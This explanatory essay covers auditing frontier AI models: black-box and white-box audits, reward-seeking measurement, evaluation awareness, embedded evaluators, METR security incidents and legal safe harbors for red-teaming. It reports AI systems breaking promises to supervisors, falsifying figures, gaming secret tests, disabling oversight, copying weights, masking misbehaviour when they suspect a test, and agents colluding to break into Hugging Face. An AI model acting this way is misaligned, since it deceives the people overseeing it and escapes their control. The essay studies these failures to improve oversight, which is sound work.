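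These results count against the idea that white-box tools automatically improve an audit. They give less support to the idea that ordinary accounts are enough. The successful black-box tools let the investigator write the start of the model's answer, continue raw text, or generate the user's next message, none of which a chat window allows. This direct control also achieved nothing until a helper model supplied varied prompts, so both permission and skilled use were necessary. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that often did not use the tools it had. It never used raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. A better investigator might also get more out of activations, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how a tool is packaged may matter less as agents improve.

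#### When activations beat more data

Deeper access did help on a narrower task. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports experiments in which auditors trained classifiers to recognise lies by four language models, varying one resource at a time. The experiments measured success by AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

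On average, an auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and the activations from one layer. The second score is only slightly higher, but it took a thirtieth of the data. Nearly all the benefit of internal access came from the first small amount, and more layers added little. The benefit also varied by model. The classifier scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral from the reply text alone, and full access raised both scores to 0.99.

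These figures come from testing the classifier on the same type of lies it was trained on. An auditor facing a new model won't have a labelled set of its lies, so the figures are better as an estimate of what activations contain than as a forecast of what an audit would find. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case. A model refused to reveal the user's gender, but its activations carried strong signals of "female" as it refused. Here too the auditor had an advantage, because it was given information about the kind of secret it was looking for.

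#### When information matters more than technique

Some planted flaws seem to be nearly undetectable by querying a model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models that secretly favoured a particular party in certain situations. Auditors tried five black-box techniques at four levels of prior knowledge, with 30 answers for each combination of technique, model and level. At the first three levels, the detection rate was 0% for every technique on every model, even though auditors at the third level knew the conditions under which the loyalty would show. Detection rose modestly at the fourth level, where they also knew whom the model favoured.

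That experiment supports the part of Casper and colleagues' argument about documents and data, though it doesn't show that white-box tools would have done better. The helpful information was about the model's origins, and an auditor who could see the training data might learn such a fact directly.

#### How far artificial flaws can be trusted

Researchers built the flaws into all of these models, and it isn't clear whether this makes auditing look easier or harder than it would be in practice. A flaw trained in deliberately over a short period may leave clearer traces in the activations than one that emerged gradually from ordinary training, which would make white-box tools look more effective than they are. But the AISI team prepared its sandbagging models to defeat particular auditors, which may make them harder to catch than models whose flaws arose by accident. Taylor and colleagues say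 that real sandbaggers could be easier to catch, because they might reason about their plan in readable text, or harder, because they might adapt to the auditor. *AuditBench* and the AISI game also used the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B, for their main results.

The percentages should not be applied to a frontier model, but the findings the experiments share are less affected by this problem. No kind of access made auditors reliable, and the benefit of deeper access depended heavily on what the auditors were looking for and how well they used that access.

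### A result that needed training checkpoints

Some questions can't be studied in a finished product. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated whether training teaches a model to please its grader, the automated process that scores its work during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards successful answers. A model that wants to please its grader will behave identically to one that wants to do what its developer intends, as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends. Researchers can tell the two models apart by their outputs only if the grader's rewards conflict with the developer's intentions.

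The researchers came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in AI deception. They created such conflicts by changing what the model believed. They wrote thousands of fictional documents (memos, news articles, training manuals) that described, for example, a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and counted how often each used the style in question.

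Let *R*₁ be the share of answers in that style when the grader supposedly likes it and the users don't, and *R*₂ the share when the preferences are the other way round. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = ln(*R*₁ / (1 − *R*₁)) − ln(*R*₂ / (1 − *R*₂)).

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The logarithms compare odds instead of percentages, so a change can still show up in a style the model already uses nearly always or hardly ever. The swap addresses a problem that spoiled the team's earlier attempts. If the documents mention only the grader, a model trying to help users may infer that they want the same thing, so its change of style doesn't show whether it is trying to please the grader or the users.

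To check the method, the team trained three versions of an open-weight OpenAI model, one to serve the grader, one to serve the user and one to serve OpenAI's leadership. In most tests, the measure correctly identified whom the version had been trained to serve. The exception was the version trained to serve users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The team thinks this version had learned its role least well.

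They then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint they fine-tuned 36 copies, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and EU law, in both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did, though the increase was clear on some sets and doubtful on others. Results for conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed comparatively little. If the later checkpoints had only absorbed the documents better, the gaps in these conflicts should have grown too.

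The most striking result came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then faced a coding task that it could finish only by using it. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task rather than honesty thus multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 early in training and by nearly 70 late in it. The late checkpoint had broken its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so most of the difference came from the copy that had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a report, showed the same pattern.

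A researcher with credits could not have done this, because the public o3 is one finished model that has been through safety training, and querying it would not show how its predecessors behaved at different points in the run. Højmark and colleagues also applied their method successfully to open-weight models, which required no permission. A version of OpenAI's open model that had learned to cheat on tests was much more sensitive to the grader than the original, with an average shift in style of 86 percentage points compared with 33. But open weights usually come without the intermediate checkpoints of a large training run, which the researchers needed to trace the trait as it grew. The study is limited to one run of one model, mainly on coding tasks, and provides no direct evidence about the o3 that customers used.

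### Models that suspect a test

The team trained the false beliefs into the model, partly because a capable model that reads about a grader in its prompt may recognise a test and give the answer it thinks the evaluator wants. The same problem affects every conclusion drawn from outputs alone. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

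Suppose, as an invented example, that a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it treats as real and never in those it treats as possible tests. If it treated every run as real, a tester who ran it 100 times would almost certainly see it misbehave. If it treats 96% of runs as possible tests, it can misbehave only in the other 4%, so the chance of misbehaviour in any one run falls to 0.4%. The tester then has a 67% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 100 runs (0.996 to the power of 100).

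Real models are unlikely to be that clear-cut, and a model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily behave better as a result. There is some evidence that this does happen, however. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company and OpenAI edited o3's chain of thought. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning in other runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Reasoning about being tested made the model look better than it was, though it did not hide the problem. Ordinary customers could not repeat this experiment because they can't read or edit the raw reasoning.

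Reading a model's reasoning is not always enough either. Anthropic examined the activations of Mythos Preview, an early Mythos model, and found signs of unspoken test awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned being tested in 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to test awareness, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, activations and versions of the model with fewer safeguards, along with any tools the developer uses to suppress test awareness. Apollo evaluates models for the leading companies and would benefit from a rule requiring such access, but the experiments support its main point that these effects are hard to measure from outside.

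Developers with white-box access may still leave outsiders unsure how to interpret a model's test results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's white-box review of Mythos 5.2 connected test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The system card gives little or no indication of how the model would have behaved if it had not been aware of being tested. Readers who can only query the model can't work out for themselves how far to discount its good results.

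*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), which summarises an AISI report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, describes white-box methods as a promising backstop that is not yet mature enough to compensate if other kinds of oversight fail. Simple probes are starting to be useful in commercial systems, but the more advanced techniques remain experimental. This assessment is consistent with the mixed results of the blind audits.

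### Which questions queries can answer

Querying has exposed faults that arose without being planted, as well as planted ones. When METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its tasks before release, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed details of a secret set of tests, and METR recorded its highest rate of detected cheating for any public model. Apollo Research has seen several commercial models disable oversight mechanisms or try to copy their own weights in test scenarios. Both findings came from observing what the models did. In the emergent misalignment work described above, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o but needed only its answers to show that it had become misaligned.

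How much a researcher can conclude from queries depends mostly on the claim.

| Question | Is black-box access enough? |
|---|---|
| Does the product give harmful or biased answers in ordinary use? | Yes, with enough varied prompts and repeated runs |
| Can somebody get around its safeguards? | Yes, if an attack works; failed attempts prove little |
| Does the model have an ability that it isn't showing? | No; fine-tuning gives a better answer |
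| Would it behave the same if it did not suspect a test? | Rarely; this usually takes edited reasoning or activations |
| Why does it behave as it does, and when did it start? | No; this takes internals, training records or checkpoints |

The first row covers a lot of useful research, including most studies of how products treat their users. A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less in this research if the prompts resemble ordinary traffic, because they then give the model little sign of a test. Results from *AuditBench* support this. Plain chat reliably uncovered flattery, self-promotion and attempts to make users emotionally attached, which appear in everyday conversation, and it found an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs.

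Reassuring results warrant more caution, because poor prompts or a model that recognises the test can also produce them. Casper and colleagues ask auditors to publish what access they had and which methods they used, so that readers can judge how far to trust such results.

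## The case for placing outside evaluators inside the company

Some evidence about a model never leaves the developer's servers, including training checkpoints, monitoring logs and models that only staff use. A developer can let outsiders examine it by hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, usually on a computer it supplies, but remain employed by another organisation. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed agreements to do this in autumn 2026. Supporters argue that outsiders otherwise arrive too late to see some failures, and that companies can't publish much of the evidence that would show whether they are being careful.

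### Failures that happen before release

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught several recent incidents, because these arose much earlier in development. Its main example is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

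In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face over several days. Two METR staff members and a contractor for the AI safety group Redwood Research later investigated. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Even a good test of the finished model would have come after the damage.

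Apollo also gives more general reasons. A misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company before its release, for instance by running copies of itself without permission or by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs and what staff do when one raises an alarm, and evaluators can't learn about these by questioning the model. Finally, a finished model may recognise a test, as the previous section described, whereas records of ordinary internal work show what it did when nobody was testing it.

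I find the general argument stronger than the example. The attack went on for days even though the company's own employees had more access than any outsider would get, so access alone does not ensure that anybody notices in time. An embedded team might also have missed the attack because it was reading the wrong logs. METR's investigation is better evidence for Apollo's case, because it shows that outsiders who can read internal records can explain a failure to the public. But METR got those records only after the attack, when OpenAI chose to give it access. Apollo again has an interest in the conclusion, since it has been working to become an embedded evaluator.

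Outsiders can also improve a developer's methods while the work is under way. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it in biology and cybersecurity. It then showed outside reviewers its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the final fine-tuning procedure in response to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting the recommendations it did not adopt. Few outside organisations could have run these experiments, but the reviewers could still find weaknesses in how OpenAI had designed them.

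### Evidence that the public cannot see

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable for its safety decisions but cannot share all of the relevant information, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

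Financial audits work in a similar way. Investors do not see a company's books, but they can read the opinion of an accountant who has examined them. Readers have to accept the expert's judgement where they cannot check the evidence, so the arrangement is only as good as the expert's competence and independence. Anthropic says that evaluators need both, and that they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult for evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices and on its hardware, and who can stay only as long as Anthropic allows.

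Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A test is hard to repeat when the model, data and logs are all confidential, but another embedded team could do it. If a developer let two organisations examine the same claim separately, readers would have a check that one organisation can't provide.

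Secrecy can also limit what the evaluator can share. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### From pledges to agreements

METR had tried a less intrusive version earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR assessed whole companies instead of individual models, so it could repeat the exercise at regular intervals regardless of model releases.

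In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on September 12.

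Companies including Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that promise while giving evaluators much less access than an employee has. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented its new scheme as meeting its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

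Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. Gyges, a critic of the plan, objects that METR has too few staff for the job and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic could not revoke. The comparison does fail on authority, because Anthropic invited METR and could remove it for asking unwelcome questions, which a bank cannot do to its supervisor.

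### What each agreement allows

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

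OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners on November 16: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit laboratory that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (which specialises in interpretability). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms. In the table, a dash means no information.

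| Agreement | People | Duration | Systems and models seen | Contact with staff | Payment | Rights over the text | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | 6 | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Internal tools and systems, nearly as for Anthropic's own risk team | Workspace in Anthropic's offices | — | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions; METR can disclose that it did | — |
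| OpenAI and Apollo Research | 6 | 4 months | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others | — | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI's dispute procedure |
| OpenAI and METR | — | — | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | — | — | METR publishes; OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays | OpenAI's dispute procedure |
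| OpenAI and Transluce | — | 6 weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chain of thought; selected alignment tests; safety documents | Works on-site | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Transluce has editorial control; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board-level safety committee |
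| OpenAI and Goodfire | — | — | Model internals, for monitoring and debugging training runs | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings | — | Goodfire publishes as the work proceeds; OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays | OpenAI's dispute procedure |

The evaluators have quite different jobs. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Nobody could settle the first or third by testing a released model. If all six people work full time, they have roughly 3,800 hours, about 16 times what the auditors in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game had.

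METR has more freedom within a single training run, where it can set its own priorities and decide what to search for, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR stress-test its monitors again.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its researchers will analyse models' internals mainly to help OpenAI's staff make safety improvements, which Mowshowitz says looks a lot like contract work. The work may be valuable, but its inclusion in the same announcement does not make it an independent audit.

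#### Results on models that only the company uses

Transluce will study how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. It will see at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it has agreed to publish nothing about such models, so its public report will cover only released ones.

This clause defeats much of the purpose Apollo gives for embedding evaluators. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked on its released models but missed deception in its newest internal model, it could publish only the first, reassuring finding. OpenAI's 2025 contracts also treated results from unreleased models as confidential, but whether a model counted as unreleased depended on its status on the proposed publication date. If the new restriction works the same way, Transluce could publish after the model's release, but waiting would not help if OpenAI never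 released it.

The findings will go without redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on them, so the work on internal models can still be useful despite the clause. But the committee will learn things that the public will not, and outsiders will have no way to tell whether it responded well.

#### Publishing the refusals

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refused a request for the transcripts of a particular training run, for example, readers would learn that those transcripts exist and that nobody outside the company has checked them.

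Apollo uses the term "meta-transparency" for the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This right is a change from OpenAI's earlier practice. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, the definition of confidential information included the terms of the agreement itself, so an assessor could not freely tell readers how the contract limited its work.

Publishing refusals also gives the company a reason to refuse less often. If readers know that OpenAI turned down a request, some will assume the answer would have embarrassed it, so a company with nothing to hide does better to say yes. But protecting trade secrets is a respectable reason to refuse, so a developer can give it every time, and readers cannot tell when it is true.

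#### What employees tell the evaluators

Apollo can talk to OpenAI's staff, but it can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in August, for example, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and report it as its own finding if it found one. Without access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions.

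Some such rule makes sense because employees misremember things, and a formal statement carries more weight than an anonymous remark because the company has to answer for it if it is false. The drawback is that OpenAI decides what happens to the information that its documents don't contain. For example, there may be no record of an engineer's worry that managers ignored a warning. Apollo could still use the engineer's remark to decide where to look, which may be the main value of these conversations.

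### A minimum standard for evaluators

Contracts that differ this much are hard for readers to compare. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for independent outside evaluations and includes a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish with their results.

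*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes several of the conditions. One is that the developer must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Another is that the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any equity stake a competitor of the developer holds in it. The checklist also includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

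The word "simultaneously" leaves a large gap, as Bak-Coleman argues. Somebody who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about past ties too, and *PNAS* treats those from the previous 48 months as relevant. The AI Evaluator Forum could close the gap by adding a line to the checklist. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors already include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

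The rule on control also has a gap, because it covers only the developer under evaluation. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but the rule on control would not stop Goodfire from working there. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with two American heart associations' rules for writing medical guidelines, which count a tie to a competing manufacturer as relevant. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects.

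His hardest objection is that evaluators want to be invited back. Transluce's pilot, for example, ends around mid-January, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it in early 2027 with a more complete assessment based on broader and deeper access. They have not settled the details, so Transluce will probably be writing about OpenAI while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the larger project. Transluce has been open about this, and its staff may well ignore the pressure. But no checklist can remove that pressure as long as the developer decides who comes back, and a finding that changed because of it would not be independent, even if every answer on the checklist were true.

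### Is it employee-like access?

Critics of OpenAI's scheme mostly compare it with what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, did so in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

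None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack, where staff message one another. Von Arx finds this a glaring omission, since an outsider discovers blind spots through colleagues. I think she is right that this access is important, because an evaluator who can only request documents has to know or guess that they exist. One who reads Slack may learn that a team is arguing about a strange result nobody has written up.

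OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and can get statements from the company about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

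All of this may be true, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI promised something else. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot, because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the partners are credible, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. The pilot can still be useful, since METR doesn't need Slack to search a training run for cheating, and Apollo's checkpoints could show changes during training that no customer could see. The missing access matters most for Apollo's wider claim that outsiders should judge the company's procedures as well as its models. Anthropic's agreement with METR looks considerably stronger for that purpose, since the six evaluators have nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk team.

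### The security cost

Each outsider with access adds an account that a thief could steal. *Update on Security at METR* (August 2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier that year. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either, but it called them near-misses and increased its spending on security.

In the March incident, a METR researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026), the application was "vibe-coded" (mostly written by an AI), and a flaw silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the exposed site and asked one of the agents for its API key, the secret code that lets a program use a model on METR's account. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth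 of public models.

METR did not notice at once because its evaluations normally use enormous numbers of tokens and it had set no spending cap. A developer had given it the credits for free. They were worth 600 times the largest grant in OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, which suggests how differently developers treat established evaluators and ordinary academics.

The May incident came closer to exposing the secrets that matter here. Attackers, probably after money, probed METR's public systems for a way to reach frontier models. They used AI agents to look for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up their passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a tool for querying the database behind its public collection of transcripts. A bug made unpublished evaluation data accessible, and the database also contained sensitive model data that should not have been there.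 The attackers tried the tool in passing but, as far as METR can tell, did not find the bug. An independent security researcher found and reported it.

Under the protections METR (2026) described in February, its researchers can view transcripts only from models they are authorised to access, and its computers run only approved applications. But the March key was on a personal server outside METR's systems, and the sensitive data in May was in a database that METR had believed to be safe.

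Neither incident involved embedded evaluators, and both are partly an argument for having them. If evaluators work on the developer's hardware, as at Anthropic and OpenAI, the company can keep its data on its own systems and apply its own monitoring. A thief who takes over an evaluator's account can still read whatever the evaluator can read. That risk grows with every model and document the company opens up, and access to Slack would expose years of internal conversation. A developer therefore has a legitimate reason to limit access, although the same limits keep evaluators away from things it would prefer them not to see.

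## The case for legal protection instead of permission

An embedded evaluator needs an invitation, and few researchers will get one. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that people who test public models in the public interest should not need an invitation. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws.) They asked developers to offer such researchers a safe harbor from lawsuits and account bans. The 23 authors drew partly on their own testing, in which they had run into the companies' rules.

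### How terms of service deter testing

To find out whether a model will write hate speech, a researcher has to ask it to. People who want to spread hate speech send the same request, and the terms of service usually forbid it whoever is asking. Longpre and colleagues compared seven developers in early 2024. The terms for the most popular systems prohibited much of the published research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. A developer could close the account of anyone who did this research, or sue them. They found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies.

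The artist Reid Southen tested Midjourney, which generates images from text. In January 2024 he and Gary Marcus reported that it had a "visual plagiarism problem", meaning it could produce images very close to copyrighted work. Midjourney suspended his account repeatedly, without warning or explanation, although it was one of the three companies with an appeals process. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account. Midjourney also added penalties to its terms, warning that if users knowingly infringed somebody's copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

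Southen co-wrote the paper, so this is his side of the story. Midjourney could also reply that he deliberately asked for the kind of image its rules forbid. But asking for such images was the only way to show that the service copied protected work.

Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had also suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. They report that losing an account also stops a researcher from doing unrelated studies, so some wait for someone else to try a risky test first. Others choose safer subjects, such as text instead of images, or share their results only with close contacts.

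This evidence is thin. It comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, and it leaves out anyone the rules deterred completely, as the authors acknowledge, so nobody knows how many studies the rules prevented. OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, and most of the legal threats in the paper involved conventional computer security research. In the closest AI example, OpenAI responded to a copyright suit by the New York Times by arguing that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

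The team also observed that most red teaming focused on OpenAI's models and on Meta's open-weight Llama 2, which researchers could test without an account. These models' popularity explains part of this. Still, if researchers avoid companies that ban people, the strictest companies will get the least scrutiny.

### The two promises

In the legal half of the proposal, a developer would promise not to threaten or sue anyone whose research follows its disclosure policy. It would treat the testing as authorised under anti-hacking law, bring no claim against researchers for bypassing technical protections, and waive any conflicting terms of service. If somebody else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

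The most important condition is that the developer must not be the sole judge of good faith. In 2024, Meta's and Anthropic's policies for security researchers both gave the company "final and sole discretion" over that judgment. A researcher who embarrassed either company would have depended on that company to decide whether the promise applied.

The technical half covers account bans, which a promise not to sue does not prevent. The developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, and would not restrict a study because it might hurt the company's interests. It would also give suspended researchers a transparent appeals process and reinstate those it had penalised wrongly.

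Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to take these decisions away from the developer. First, universities, nonprofits or the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US scheme that shares computing and data with researchers, could approve researchers in advance. Each institution would give its own people access through traceable keys and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan has already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Second, researchers could appeal after a suspension, ideally to an independent reviewer, with published criteria and outcomes. Longpre and colleagues recognise that a company could weaken the first method by accepting only a few partners or excluding its critics.

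In return, researchers would have to:

- test only the systems that the policy covers;
- report vulnerabilities promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or where publication would break the law;
- avoid violating privacy, disrupting services, destroying data or spoiling the product for other users;
- stay out of other people's data, and if a flaw exposes some, stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies.

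These duties come from computer security, where companies and outside hackers have worked under similar rules for years. Brundage and colleagues also want protection from lawsuits and account bans, but not blanket immunity. They point out that developers needn't wait for legislation, because they can use their own websites to publish testing permissions and a promise not to retaliate.

### What US law says about testing a model

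The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. Whether a forbidden prompt counts as either is a complicated legal question. Many violations are also crimes. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but this does not stop a company from suing. The department's definition also covers only security flaws, so it may not include research into whether a chatbot gives racist advice.

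Section 1201 of the Copyright Act prohibits circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Congress was worried about piracy, but the ban can also affect people who test software, because software is under copyright too. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Good-faith security research already has an exemption.

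In the round that began in 2023, a petitioner asked for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. Academics and security groups supported the request and widened it to research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. They said three kinds of technical measure hindered researchers: account logins, rate limits and the safeguards that block harmful outputs.

In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register recommended against the exemption. Supporters had to show that, without section 1201, researchers could lawfully get the access they needed. She found that the actual obstacle was the companies' control of their own closed services. A banned researcher who opens another account is still using a valid password, and most federal trial courts have held that this is not circumvention. It was also unclear whether somebody who prompts a model through a website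 ever gains access to a copyrighted work. The Register also quoted the safe harbor paper's warning that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions.

The Librarian followed her advice, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office as saying that the decision was not a statement about the merits of the research. Another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, would have supported an exemption similar to the one for security research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

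Researchers lost less than the headlines suggest if the Register was right that the usual ways of testing a chatbot don't violate section 1201 and so need no exemption. But she had limited evidence and her view does not bind a judge, so a company's lawyers could still send a threatening letter. Her reasoning also makes the technical half of the proposal look more important than the legal half, since a developer can end a study by closing the researcher's account without going to court.

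The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened the next round of exemption rulemaking in June and issued its notice of proposed rules on October 28. If it keeps to the schedule of the last round, new exemptions will follow in October 2027. The office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* includes a request to keep the exemption for good-faith security research.

State AI laws have not provided this protection. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills on frontier AI in seven states. Four of the bills are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills regulate large developers and create no new offence for researchers. None contains a safe harbor for people who use a frontier model in authorised security research, such as testing a client's network.

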